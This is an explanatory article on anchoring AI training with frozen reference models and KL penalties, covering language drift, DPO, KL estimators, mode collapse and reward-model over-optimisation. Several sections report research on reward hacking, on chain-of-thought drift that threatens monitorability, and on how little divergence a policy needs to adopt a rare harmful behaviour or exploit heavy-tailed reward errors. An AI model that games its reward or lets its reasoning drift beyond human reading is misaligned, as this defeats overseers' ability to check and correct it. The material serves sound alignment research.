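# Frozen reference partners and policies as anchors against drift in AI training

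## What does it mean to anchor a policy, and why do policies drift?

Anchoring a machine-learning system means tying it during training to something that stays fixed or changes slowly. Developers of language models commonly do this by comparing the model in training with a frozen copy of itself. Researchers who train programs to negotiate, drive or play board games have also used records of human play, groups of agents that include older versions, and partners whose weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) never change. All of these are used to limit drift, in which a system moves away from human language, human conventions or intended behaviour while its measured score rises or holds steady.

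Drift happens in the system's policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next word or piece of a word. For a simulated car, the situation is what the sensors report, and an action might be a turn of the wheel. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on what people did, adjusting it until it predicts their choices well, without using a score. In reinforcement learning, the policy has no correct answers to copy. It acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely.

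Training an agent for a task that involves other agents requires partners, and human partners are slow and expensive. The usual substitute is self-play, in which the other agents are copies of the learner. Self-play has a very good record in chess and Go because they are two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains, no opponent can exploit a fully converged self-play strategy. That guarantee does not extend to cooperation. Cars that train together in a simulator may learn never to hit one another and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they are deployed. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about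 language. It argues that agents that learned from scratch to cooperate over an open text channel would almost certainly not end up using English, and that more computing power would not help.

### Two pictures and two words

A very small game is enough to show the problem. There are two pictures, one red and one blue. The speaker knows which picture is the target and sends one word, "red" or "blue". The listener sees both pictures but not which is the target, receives the word and picks. Both score 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. Average scores depend on how each side uses the words:

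| | Listener uses the English meanings | Listener uses the swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker uses the English meanings** | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Speaker uses the swapped meanings** | 0 | 1.0 |

If two policies start at random and train together, chance soon makes one pairing of word and picture slightly more common than the other. That pairing earns points a little more often, so training strengthens it in both policies, and they end in one of the two corners that score 1.0. The reward does not favour the English corner. If a person then replaces the trained listener, the English speaker still scores 1.0, but the swapped speaker scores 0, which is worse than the 0.5 the person would get by ignoring the speaker and guessing.

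The table has the same structure as a standard example in the philosophy of convention, in which two friends want to meet for dinner and don't mind which of two restaurants they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out David Lewis's account, in which a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a coordination problem of this kind. Because the solution is arbitrary, reward cannot select the human one. It is self-perpetuating because once a pair has settled on the swapped code, a speaker that tries the English word loses the point, so further training entrenches the mistake. The odds of settling on English also fall as the vocabulary grows. With ten pictures and ten words, English is one of 3,628,800 codes that score perfectly.

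The obvious remedy is to train both sides on human language first. That would be enough in the two-picture game, where any move away from English loses points, but most tasks don't penalize every such move. A reward for correct final answers in arithmetic, for example, depends on the answer alone, so the wording of the working can change freely as long as the answer is right. Sometimes a task even rewards moving away from English. A speaker that has to distinguish two very similar pictures may earn more from a private signal than from any caption a person would write. The listener may also still be in training, in which case it can adjust to a speaker's slip that would have lost a point with a listener fixed on English. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes training as selecting for successful coordination between sender and receiver, whatever a human reader would take the message to mean.

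### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. Suppose the target picture shows a red ball on a table and the other shows a blue ball on a table.

- **Structural drift** is loss of grammar and fluency. The speaker sends "ball ball red red on on".
- **Semantic drift** is loss of literal accuracy. The speaker sends "a red dog is on the table", a perfectly good English sentence in which "dog" has come to stand for balls.
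- **Pragmatic drift** leaves both grammar and accuracy intact. The speaker sends "there is a ball on the table", which is true. It is equally true of the blue picture, so a person has to guess, but the listener has learned that this sentence goes with red and "the table has a ball on it" goes with blue.

Preventing one kind of drift may not prevent another. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) illustrates the difference between fluency and meaning with a speaker that intends to convey two elephants and a lion. If the message only has to be plausible English, "democracy is a political system" is valid.

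The kinds of drift also differ in how easy they are to detect. Lazaridou and colleagues propose measuring structural drift by the probability that a general language model gives to the message, and semantic drift by the probability from a model that also sees the target picture. The sentence about the ball on the table would pass both tests. Pragmatic drift depends on what a person would take the message to mean, so their proxy for it is the gap between the trained listener's success and a human listener's, which requires recruiting people to measure.

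### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average log ratio of P to Q, weighted by how often each outcome occurs under P. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

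Take the two-picture game with the red picture as target. A reference speaker Q sends "red" with probability 0.9 and "blue" with probability 0.1. After some training the policy P sends each word half the time. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats,

D(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The two orders give different values, which is one reason "KL distance" is a loose term, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With the policy first, the divergence is large when the policy puts probability on something the reference rarely does (here, saying "blue"), while with the reference first, it is large when the policy neglects something the reference does often. For example, a policy that always says "red" is only 0.105 nats from the reference when the policy comes first, but the divergence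 is infinite when the reference comes first, because the reference says "blue" one time in ten and the policy never does.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a formal account of why language models drift. It defines drift as the KL divergence KL(human ‖ model), averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute the human distribution, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown. They prove that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering and the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can drift without limit while its expected reward holds or rises. Supervised training limits drift because its loss grows whenever the model gives low probability to text in the dataset, and the dataset itself sits at a fixed divergence from human language. A model whose supervised loss keeps falling therefore can't drift indefinitely.

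The "no upper limit" result is weaker than it sounds, because the divergence, taken in this order, grows without bound as the model's probability for any one thing that people write approaches zero. A model that writes clear prose but almost never uses one particular phrase could in principle score as badly as one that writes gibberish. The proof also covers only what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller say explicitly that permitting drift is not the same as causing it. They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of tasks that force the model to find behaviour it did not already have.

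### Where an anchor can sit

Bakhtin and colleagues use "anchor policy" to mean a fixed policy, learned from human games, that their agent is penalized for straying from. Other anchors work quite differently, and it helps to ask what each one compares the policy with.

A KL penalty subtracts β · KL(policy‖reference) from the reward in the training objective, where β is a coefficient that sets the penalty's strength. The divergence compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the words the policy has just produced. In the two-picture game, the penalty breaks the tie between the two codes, which both earn a reward of 1.0. With the reference speaker above, the penalty is 0.105β for a policy that always says "red" for the red picture and 2.303β for one that always says "blue", so English scores higher for any positive β. When moving away from English increases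 the reward, the result also depends on the size of β.

An anchor can also be a set of human examples. The trainer mixes supervised updates on these examples into the reinforcement learning, so the policy is compared with what people did in the situations the examples cover. Lerer and Peysakhovich add a term to self-play that trains the agent to predict a small sample of behaviour from the group it will join. Language-model developers have mixed ordinary pretraining text into reward training for similar reasons. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call the combination of supervised updates and self-play "supervised self-play" and explain its appeal by saying that the language the designers want has to both agree with the examples and earn high reward. In the two-picture game, a single recorded use of "red"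 for the red picture would be enough, because the example fixes one word and the reward then fixes the other.

These two anchors correct different kinds of drift. Minimising prediction error on human examples is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence with the human data as the first argument, as Lambert derives, so supervised updates mainly correct a policy for no longer doing things people do. The usual KL penalty puts the policy first, so it mainly corrects the policy for starting to do things the reference would not.

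A frozen partner is part of the environment, and it tests the effects of a message instead of comparing probabilities. The test is whether a listener that learned English earlier, and has not changed since, still picks the right picture. With such a listener, the swapped code scores 0 during training, just as it would with a person. But the test only catches errors that change the listener's response. If the listener reacts only to "red", then "red of of ball" passes. Designers can also freeze the speaker. Lowe and colleagues describe a schedule in which the speaker's weights stay fixed after supervised training, an idea they take from Facebook's negotiating agents.

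The final option is to anchor the policy to a population of partners. The policy trains with many of them, perhaps including its own past versions, and is compared with whatever they can all understand. A private code shared with one partner then earns little reward because it fails with the rest. But a population contains no human convention unless somebody puts one there. A hundred speakers and listeners that train together from scratch can all settle on the swapped code and then reinforce it in one another. Past versions guard against this only if some of them date from when the policy still used English.

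### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People anchor policies for different reasons, and an anchor that serves one of them may do little for another.

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check an output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The legibility rating covers grammar, vocabulary and how understandable the reasoning is, but not whether the reasoning is good. A separate rating covers whether all the reasoning needed for the answer is there. Faithfulness, the agreement between the written reasoning and the computation that produced the answer, is separate from both. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readable reasoning and faithful reasoning as separate conditions for monitoring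 a model, with language drift as a threat to readability and after-the-fact rationalisation as a threat to faithfulness. Fluent reasoning that had no part in producing the answer would be readable but not faithful.

Human-compatibility is how well a policy performs when its partners are people. It neither requires legibility nor follows from it. A simulated car that keeps to the correct side of the road is compatible with human drivers even if nobody can interpret its network, while the message "there is a ball on the table" is easy to read but doesn't help a human partner choose the right picture.

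Reward hacking is possible because the reward that designers can measure, the proxy, can differ from the outcome they want, the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define both proxies and hacking relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their examples, the designers of a traffic controller want short commutes and reward average speed. The two go together in ordinary driving, but a controller that kept slow cars from joining the road would raise the average speed and leave commuters stranded. The base policy therefore determines both what counts as a proxy and the threshold for hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating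 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same threshold, which is fairly lenient because a policy that games the proxy but still achieves a slightly higher true reward than the base policy does not count as hacking.

The aims sometimes overlap. Suppose the designer of the two-picture game wanted a speaker that people understand, and started with one that used English. The swapped code then fails on compatibility and also counts as reward hacking, because the true reward falls from 1 to 0 while the measured reward stays at 1. But a model can fail at one aim without failing at the others. A model that solves problems correctly in a shorthand no one else can read has lost legibility without hacking its reward. A model can also hack its reward while staying legible, for example by writing clear nonsense that agrees with a grader who likes agreement.

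## How does a KL penalty to a reference model work?

For a prompt x, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where π_ref is the reference model and the average E runs over responses y that the policy generates. The reward r often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. The reference is usually the model as it stood just before reinforcement learning began. The coefficient β works as a price: at β = 0.1, each extra nat of divergence has to bring in at least 0.1 of reward.

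### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the best policy has an exact formula. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now build a new distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

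Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this back into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Lambert uses this rearrangement to show that maximising reward under a KL penalty is the same task as matching a target distribution.

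Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.912 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e and e², which turn the reference probabilities into 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their total, 1.75, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference to 0.81, at a divergence of 0.25 nats. At β = 0.25 the average reward reaches 1.91, but the divergence grows to 2.54 nats.

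A policy that always gave C would get the full reward of 2 and have a KL divergence of 3.00 nats from the reference. At β = 1 its net score is −1.00, which is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.25 its net score is 1.25, compared with 1.27 for the optimum, so the penalty hardly discourages it.

The formula multiplies the reference probability, so a response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give every token at least some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a reference, every action keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum. But a tiny reference probability can be almost as restrictive as zero. If the reference produces a response one time in a trillion, it needs about 27 more points of reward than A to become equally likely at β = 1.

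### From melodies to chatbots

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. They kept a fixed copy of the network as the prior and trained another copy to follow rules from music theory. The rules could not capture everything that makes a melody good, so the prior had to supply the rest. Listeners rated the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's.

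Jaques and colleagues also compared the full penalty with a simpler version that only adds the log of the reference probability to the reward. The best policy under the simpler version is deterministic. In the three-response example at β = 1, it would always give A, because A's total of −0.36 is slightly higher than B's −0.39. The full penalty also subtracts the log of the policy's own probability, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices and produces the mixture in the table.

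*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy was trained to maximise the reward model's score minus the penalty. The penalty kept the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been accurate. On tasks where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. On the descriptive-writing task, labellers preferred continuations from a model tuned with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time.

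Runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues fixed a target divergence instead, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step. They also checked how close training gets to π* by using a known sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the optimum directly. After 2 million continuations the trained policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. Training may therefore stop before the policy reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

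According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made it common to put the KL penalty inside the reward, although without a formal justification. Lambert recounts that InstructGPT's developers also mixed pretraining text into the reward training because performance on public language benchmarks had dropped.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

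In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offer a justification based on Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior, multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and renormalises. The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the three-response example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 14. The reward multiplies them by e², about 7.4, giving posterior odds of 0.53, which matches the table's probabilities of 0.21 for C and 0.40 for A.

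Korbak and colleagues argue that, without a KL penalty, maximising reward leads to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. They conclude that reward maximisation is the wrong framework for language models, because people want these models to produce a range of outputs. They would rather choose a target distribution and then, as a separate step, find a way to sample from it. One way is to train the model. Another is to leave the weights unchanged, generate responses from the reference model and discard the unacceptable ones.

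The mathematics is sound, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard method of approximating Bayesian posteriors. But calling the reward "evidence" may make the result sound better founded than it is. The update treats a reward model's mistakes the same way as its correct judgements, and the designers decide how much the evidence counts when they choose β. Korbak and colleagues accept that their account gives little help with choosing such settings.

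### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same optimum to avoid training a separate reward model. The rearranged formula in the derivation, r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z, expresses a reward in terms of probabilities. Z is a problem because it sums over every possible response. But preference data come in pairs, and the usual statistical model of preferences, Bradley–Terry, makes the chance that people prefer one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Training then minimises

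−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the response people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The policy itself now acts as the reward model. In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratio is 1.44 for C and −0.56 for A. The difference is 2.0, exactly the gap between their rewards.

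The reference model still appears in both ratios, but it constrains the policy less tightly than the formula for π* implies. If the policy halves its probability for both responses in a pair, the loss does not change, and the removed probability must go to text outside the pair. Lambert describes one proposed fix, an extra term that rewards high probability for the preferred response independently of the other response.

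### Estimating the divergence from samples

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer has to calculate the penalty at every step. An exact value would require a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' model had 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) to choose from and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which makes more than 10¹¹² possibilities. Trainers therefore estimate the divergence from the responses the policy happens to produce:

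1. The policy generates a response, one token at a time.
2. The policy and the reference model each process the finished response and give a log-probability for every token in it.
3. At each token, the trainer subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's. The result is the log-ratio.
4. The trainer multiplies each log-ratio by β and subtracts it from the reward at that token. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so every earlier token carries the penalty alone.

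The log-ratios add up to an estimate of the divergence for the whole response. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and a single log-ratio can be negative even though the true divergence never is. Researchers have therefore used other formulas, which Liu and colleagues label k1, k2 and k3. The two-picture game shows how they differ, with the same policy (0.5 for each word) and reference (0.9 for "red", 0.1 for "blue") as before, 0.511 nats apart. With δ standing for the reference's probability divided by the policy's, the estimates are:

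| Estimator | Formula | Policy sends "red" | Policy sends "blue" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln δ | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | ½(ln δ)² | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | δ − 1 − ln δ | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

Here k3 looks like the best choice because it has the right average, is never negative and varies much less than k1. Liu and colleagues warn that this lower variance depends on the two distributions being fairly close. When their tails differ a lot, the variance of k3 can be infinite.

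### In the reward or in the loss

Even with a good estimate of the divergence, training may not reduce it. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the objective, and this gradient depends on where the trainer puts the estimate.

Training treats a penalty in the reward as a fixed number and makes the response less likely in proportion to it. If the penalty is instead part of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the software differentiates it to calculate how the weights affect it. But the weights also affect which responses the policy produces, and the software cannot differentiate through that random draw.

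With k1, the omission removes the anchor completely. The reference's probability does not depend on the policy's weights, so it disappears when the software differentiates the formula, and the remaining term averages to zero. A trainer who puts k1 in the loss can therefore see an accurate estimate of the divergence even though the loss applies no systematic pull towards the reference.

k3 matters more in practice, because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, puts it in the loss. Liu and colleagues calculate that the correct push on a response is ln(π/π_ref), while k3 in the loss gives 1 − π_ref/π. The two nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy has made a response 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference, the correct push is 6.9 and k3 gives just under 1. If the policy has made it one-thousandth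 as likely, the correct push is −6.9 and k3 gives −999. The k3 pull is therefore weak on responses that are rare under the reference, and occasionally enormous when the policy produces a response it has nearly stopped giving. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) attributes this to the k3 loss following the gradient of the opposite KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), at each token. A trainer who meant to discourage responses that are unlikely under the reference is mainly discouraging the policy from dropping responses that are likely under it.

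To see whether any of this affects results, the researchers behind *A Comedy of Estimators* trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with four values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
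| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

The runs with k1 in the loss should have matched runs with no penalty, and the stable ones did. In the unstable runs, a term that averages to zero probably still added enough noise to disrupt training. Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside Qwen's training. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

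These results are good evidence against using k3 in the reward and reasonable support for using k1 there by default. They are less useful for explaining why k1 does better than k3 in the loss. Raising β lowered accuracy in both settings, and the same β doesn't pull equally hard toward the reference in each, so the gap may be partly due to the strength of the penalty as well as bias. The experiments also measured correct answers, not how far the models' writing had moved from the reference.

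In large training runs, the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the policy. The trainer then has to reweight each response by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the older copy was. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly leave this weight out. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weight each version of the penalty needs.

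### When the target itself has little variety

Even a perfect implementation only brings the policy to π*, and π* may contain very little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, show this by comparing two responses at the optimum. The normaliser Z cancels, leaving

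ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the better response becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. The other response keeps a non-zero probability, consistent with the theorem about full-support references, but in practice it will never be sampled. Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty avoids collapse therefore needs a condition on β.

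When two responses have equal rewards, as often happens in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1, the second term vanishes and the responses keep the ratio they had under the reference. If the reference gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, whatever the value of β. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result for policies that have finished training.

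When one response has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In the three-response example, B and C are equally likely at β = 0.62. B, which has the higher reference probability, is more likely above that value, and C, which has the higher reward, is more likely below it.

Many researchers have blamed the order of the KL divergence. Putting the policy first, which they call reverse KL, has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL, with the reference first, has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these reputations come from fitting simple curves to complicated distributions. A single bell curve cannot cover two separate peaks, but a language model can represent both, and either divergence then leads it to match them. With forward KL as the penalty, the optimum becomes

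π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.85. C still dominates, and equal rewards still preserve the reference's ratios. One difference is that forward KL can give probability to a high-reward response that the reference never produces.

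*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) disagrees, based on experiments in which reverse KL produced a single style of solution and forward KL produced several. The two findings may be compatible, because GX-Chen and colleagues' theory describes the end point of training, and practical training stops earlier. A forward-KL term averaged over the reference model's own answers also keeps pushing the policy to give probability to solutions it has stopped producing, which could preserve variety during training.

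Raising β is the obvious response to collapse caused by unequal rewards. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a higher β preserved more kinds of solution in a small Qwen model but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes all the responses in a batch that score above a threshold and finds the one, z, with the highest probability under the reference model. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward r(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. If two correct solutions have reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 and β = 0.1, the rarer one's reward rises from 1 to 1.27, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

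In one test of MARA, a model earned the same reward for printing either 1 or 2. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up printing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs printed both about equally often. The theory does not fully explain the results under the ordinary penalty, because equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio and no run should have come to favour 2. Chance during training must have contributed. On open-ended chat prompts, MARA scored higher than two standard algorithms under a reward model not used in its training. It also raised most measures of variety, but not the one based on differences in meaning.

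Whether a lopsided target is a problem depends on the anchor's purpose. Someone searching for new drug molecules, another task on which GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA, wants to find every good candidate. But someone who wants a model to keep writing as people do may want it to keep favoring a phrase that the reference uses 15 times as often as its synonym. MARA removes this preference among all responses above the threshold, and it gives larger bonuses to responses that are less likely under the reference. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct solution in garbled English would get a larger bonus than the same solution in clear prose.

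## When does a KL penalty fail to stop reward hacking?

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately. Testing this requires comparing the measured reward with the true reward throughout training, and paying people for that many judgements would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels.

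They then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights.

### The over-optimisation curve

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

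best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. In the formulas, that point comes well after the peak. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is e², or about 7.4, times as large. A developer who slightly overshoots the peak therefore loses some of the gain but still has a better policy than the original.

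Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one, at several strengths, didn't change the gold score at any given divergence but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping training early would have. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

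*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data in the original experiments but did not identify an explicit law for how much extra data helps.

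Later evidence gives less support to the finding that the KL penalty acts only as early stopping. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared KL-penalised training with a method that rewards variety but has no reference model. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method without a reference over-optimised quickly at learning rates above 10⁻⁷, while KL-penalised training was stable at 10⁻⁶. The experiments also suggest that divergence is an unreliable warning sign, because models of two other sizes reached similar divergences without collapsing.

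An anchor may not be the best way to get this stability, though. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. In one run, a small model trained on school mathematics with rewards from a language-model judge, and its true accuracy collapsed just as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented this and did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. It targets only sharp errors, so the policy could still exploit a reward model that is wrong in the same way over a broad range of responses.

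Lambert says in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that rewards from a program that checks the answer are much less prone to over-optimisation than rewards from a reward model.

### How little a rare outcome costs

Suppose the reference model does something harmful with probability p. The smallest KL divergence from the reference that makes this behavior certain is −ln p. A policy reaches this minimum by producing only the responses that contain the behavior, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

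If an outcome has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, making it certain adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence. Over a 1,000-token response, that is about 0.007 nats per token, which would be easy to miss on a chart of the per-token average. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.35, so the change still increases the penalized reward if the reward error is larger than that. For a one-in-a-million outcome the divergence is 13.8 nats, only twice as much, although the outcome is a thousand times rarer. The policy also doesn't have to produce the outcome every time, and raising the probability of the first outcome from 0.001 to 0.1 adds only 0.37 nats.

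Useful training involves similar amounts of divergence. Best-of-1,000 sampling produces 5.9 nats, and Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for one of their tasks. A penalty that allows enough divergence for ordinary improvement therefore usually allows enough for a rare, harmful habit. The same 6.9 nats could also come from a slight change of tone in every sentence. Gao and colleagues make a similar point when they warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while other changes increase divergence without affecting either reward.

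### When the reward has a heavy tail

Whether the policy gains by moving towards a rare outcome depends on how large the reward can get as outcomes become rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The crucial property is whether X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of X exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

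Suppose that under the reference model the chance that the proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t², for t above 1. Rewards above 1,000,000 then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that moves 0.1% of its probability onto them gains at least about 1,000 in average proxy reward, and about 2,000 if those outcomes keep their relative probabilities. The divergence is

0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 ln(0.999) ≈ 0.020 nats.

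Targeting even higher rewards takes less KL divergence for the same gain. Moving one millionth of the probability onto rewards above 1,000,000,000 raises the average reward by the same 2,000, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. The policy behaves like the reference almost all the time, so its average true value need not rise at all.

If the reward has an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, a small KL divergence can't produce a large gain in average reward. A divergence of 0.020 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.21, and raising it by 1,000 requires at least 993 nats.

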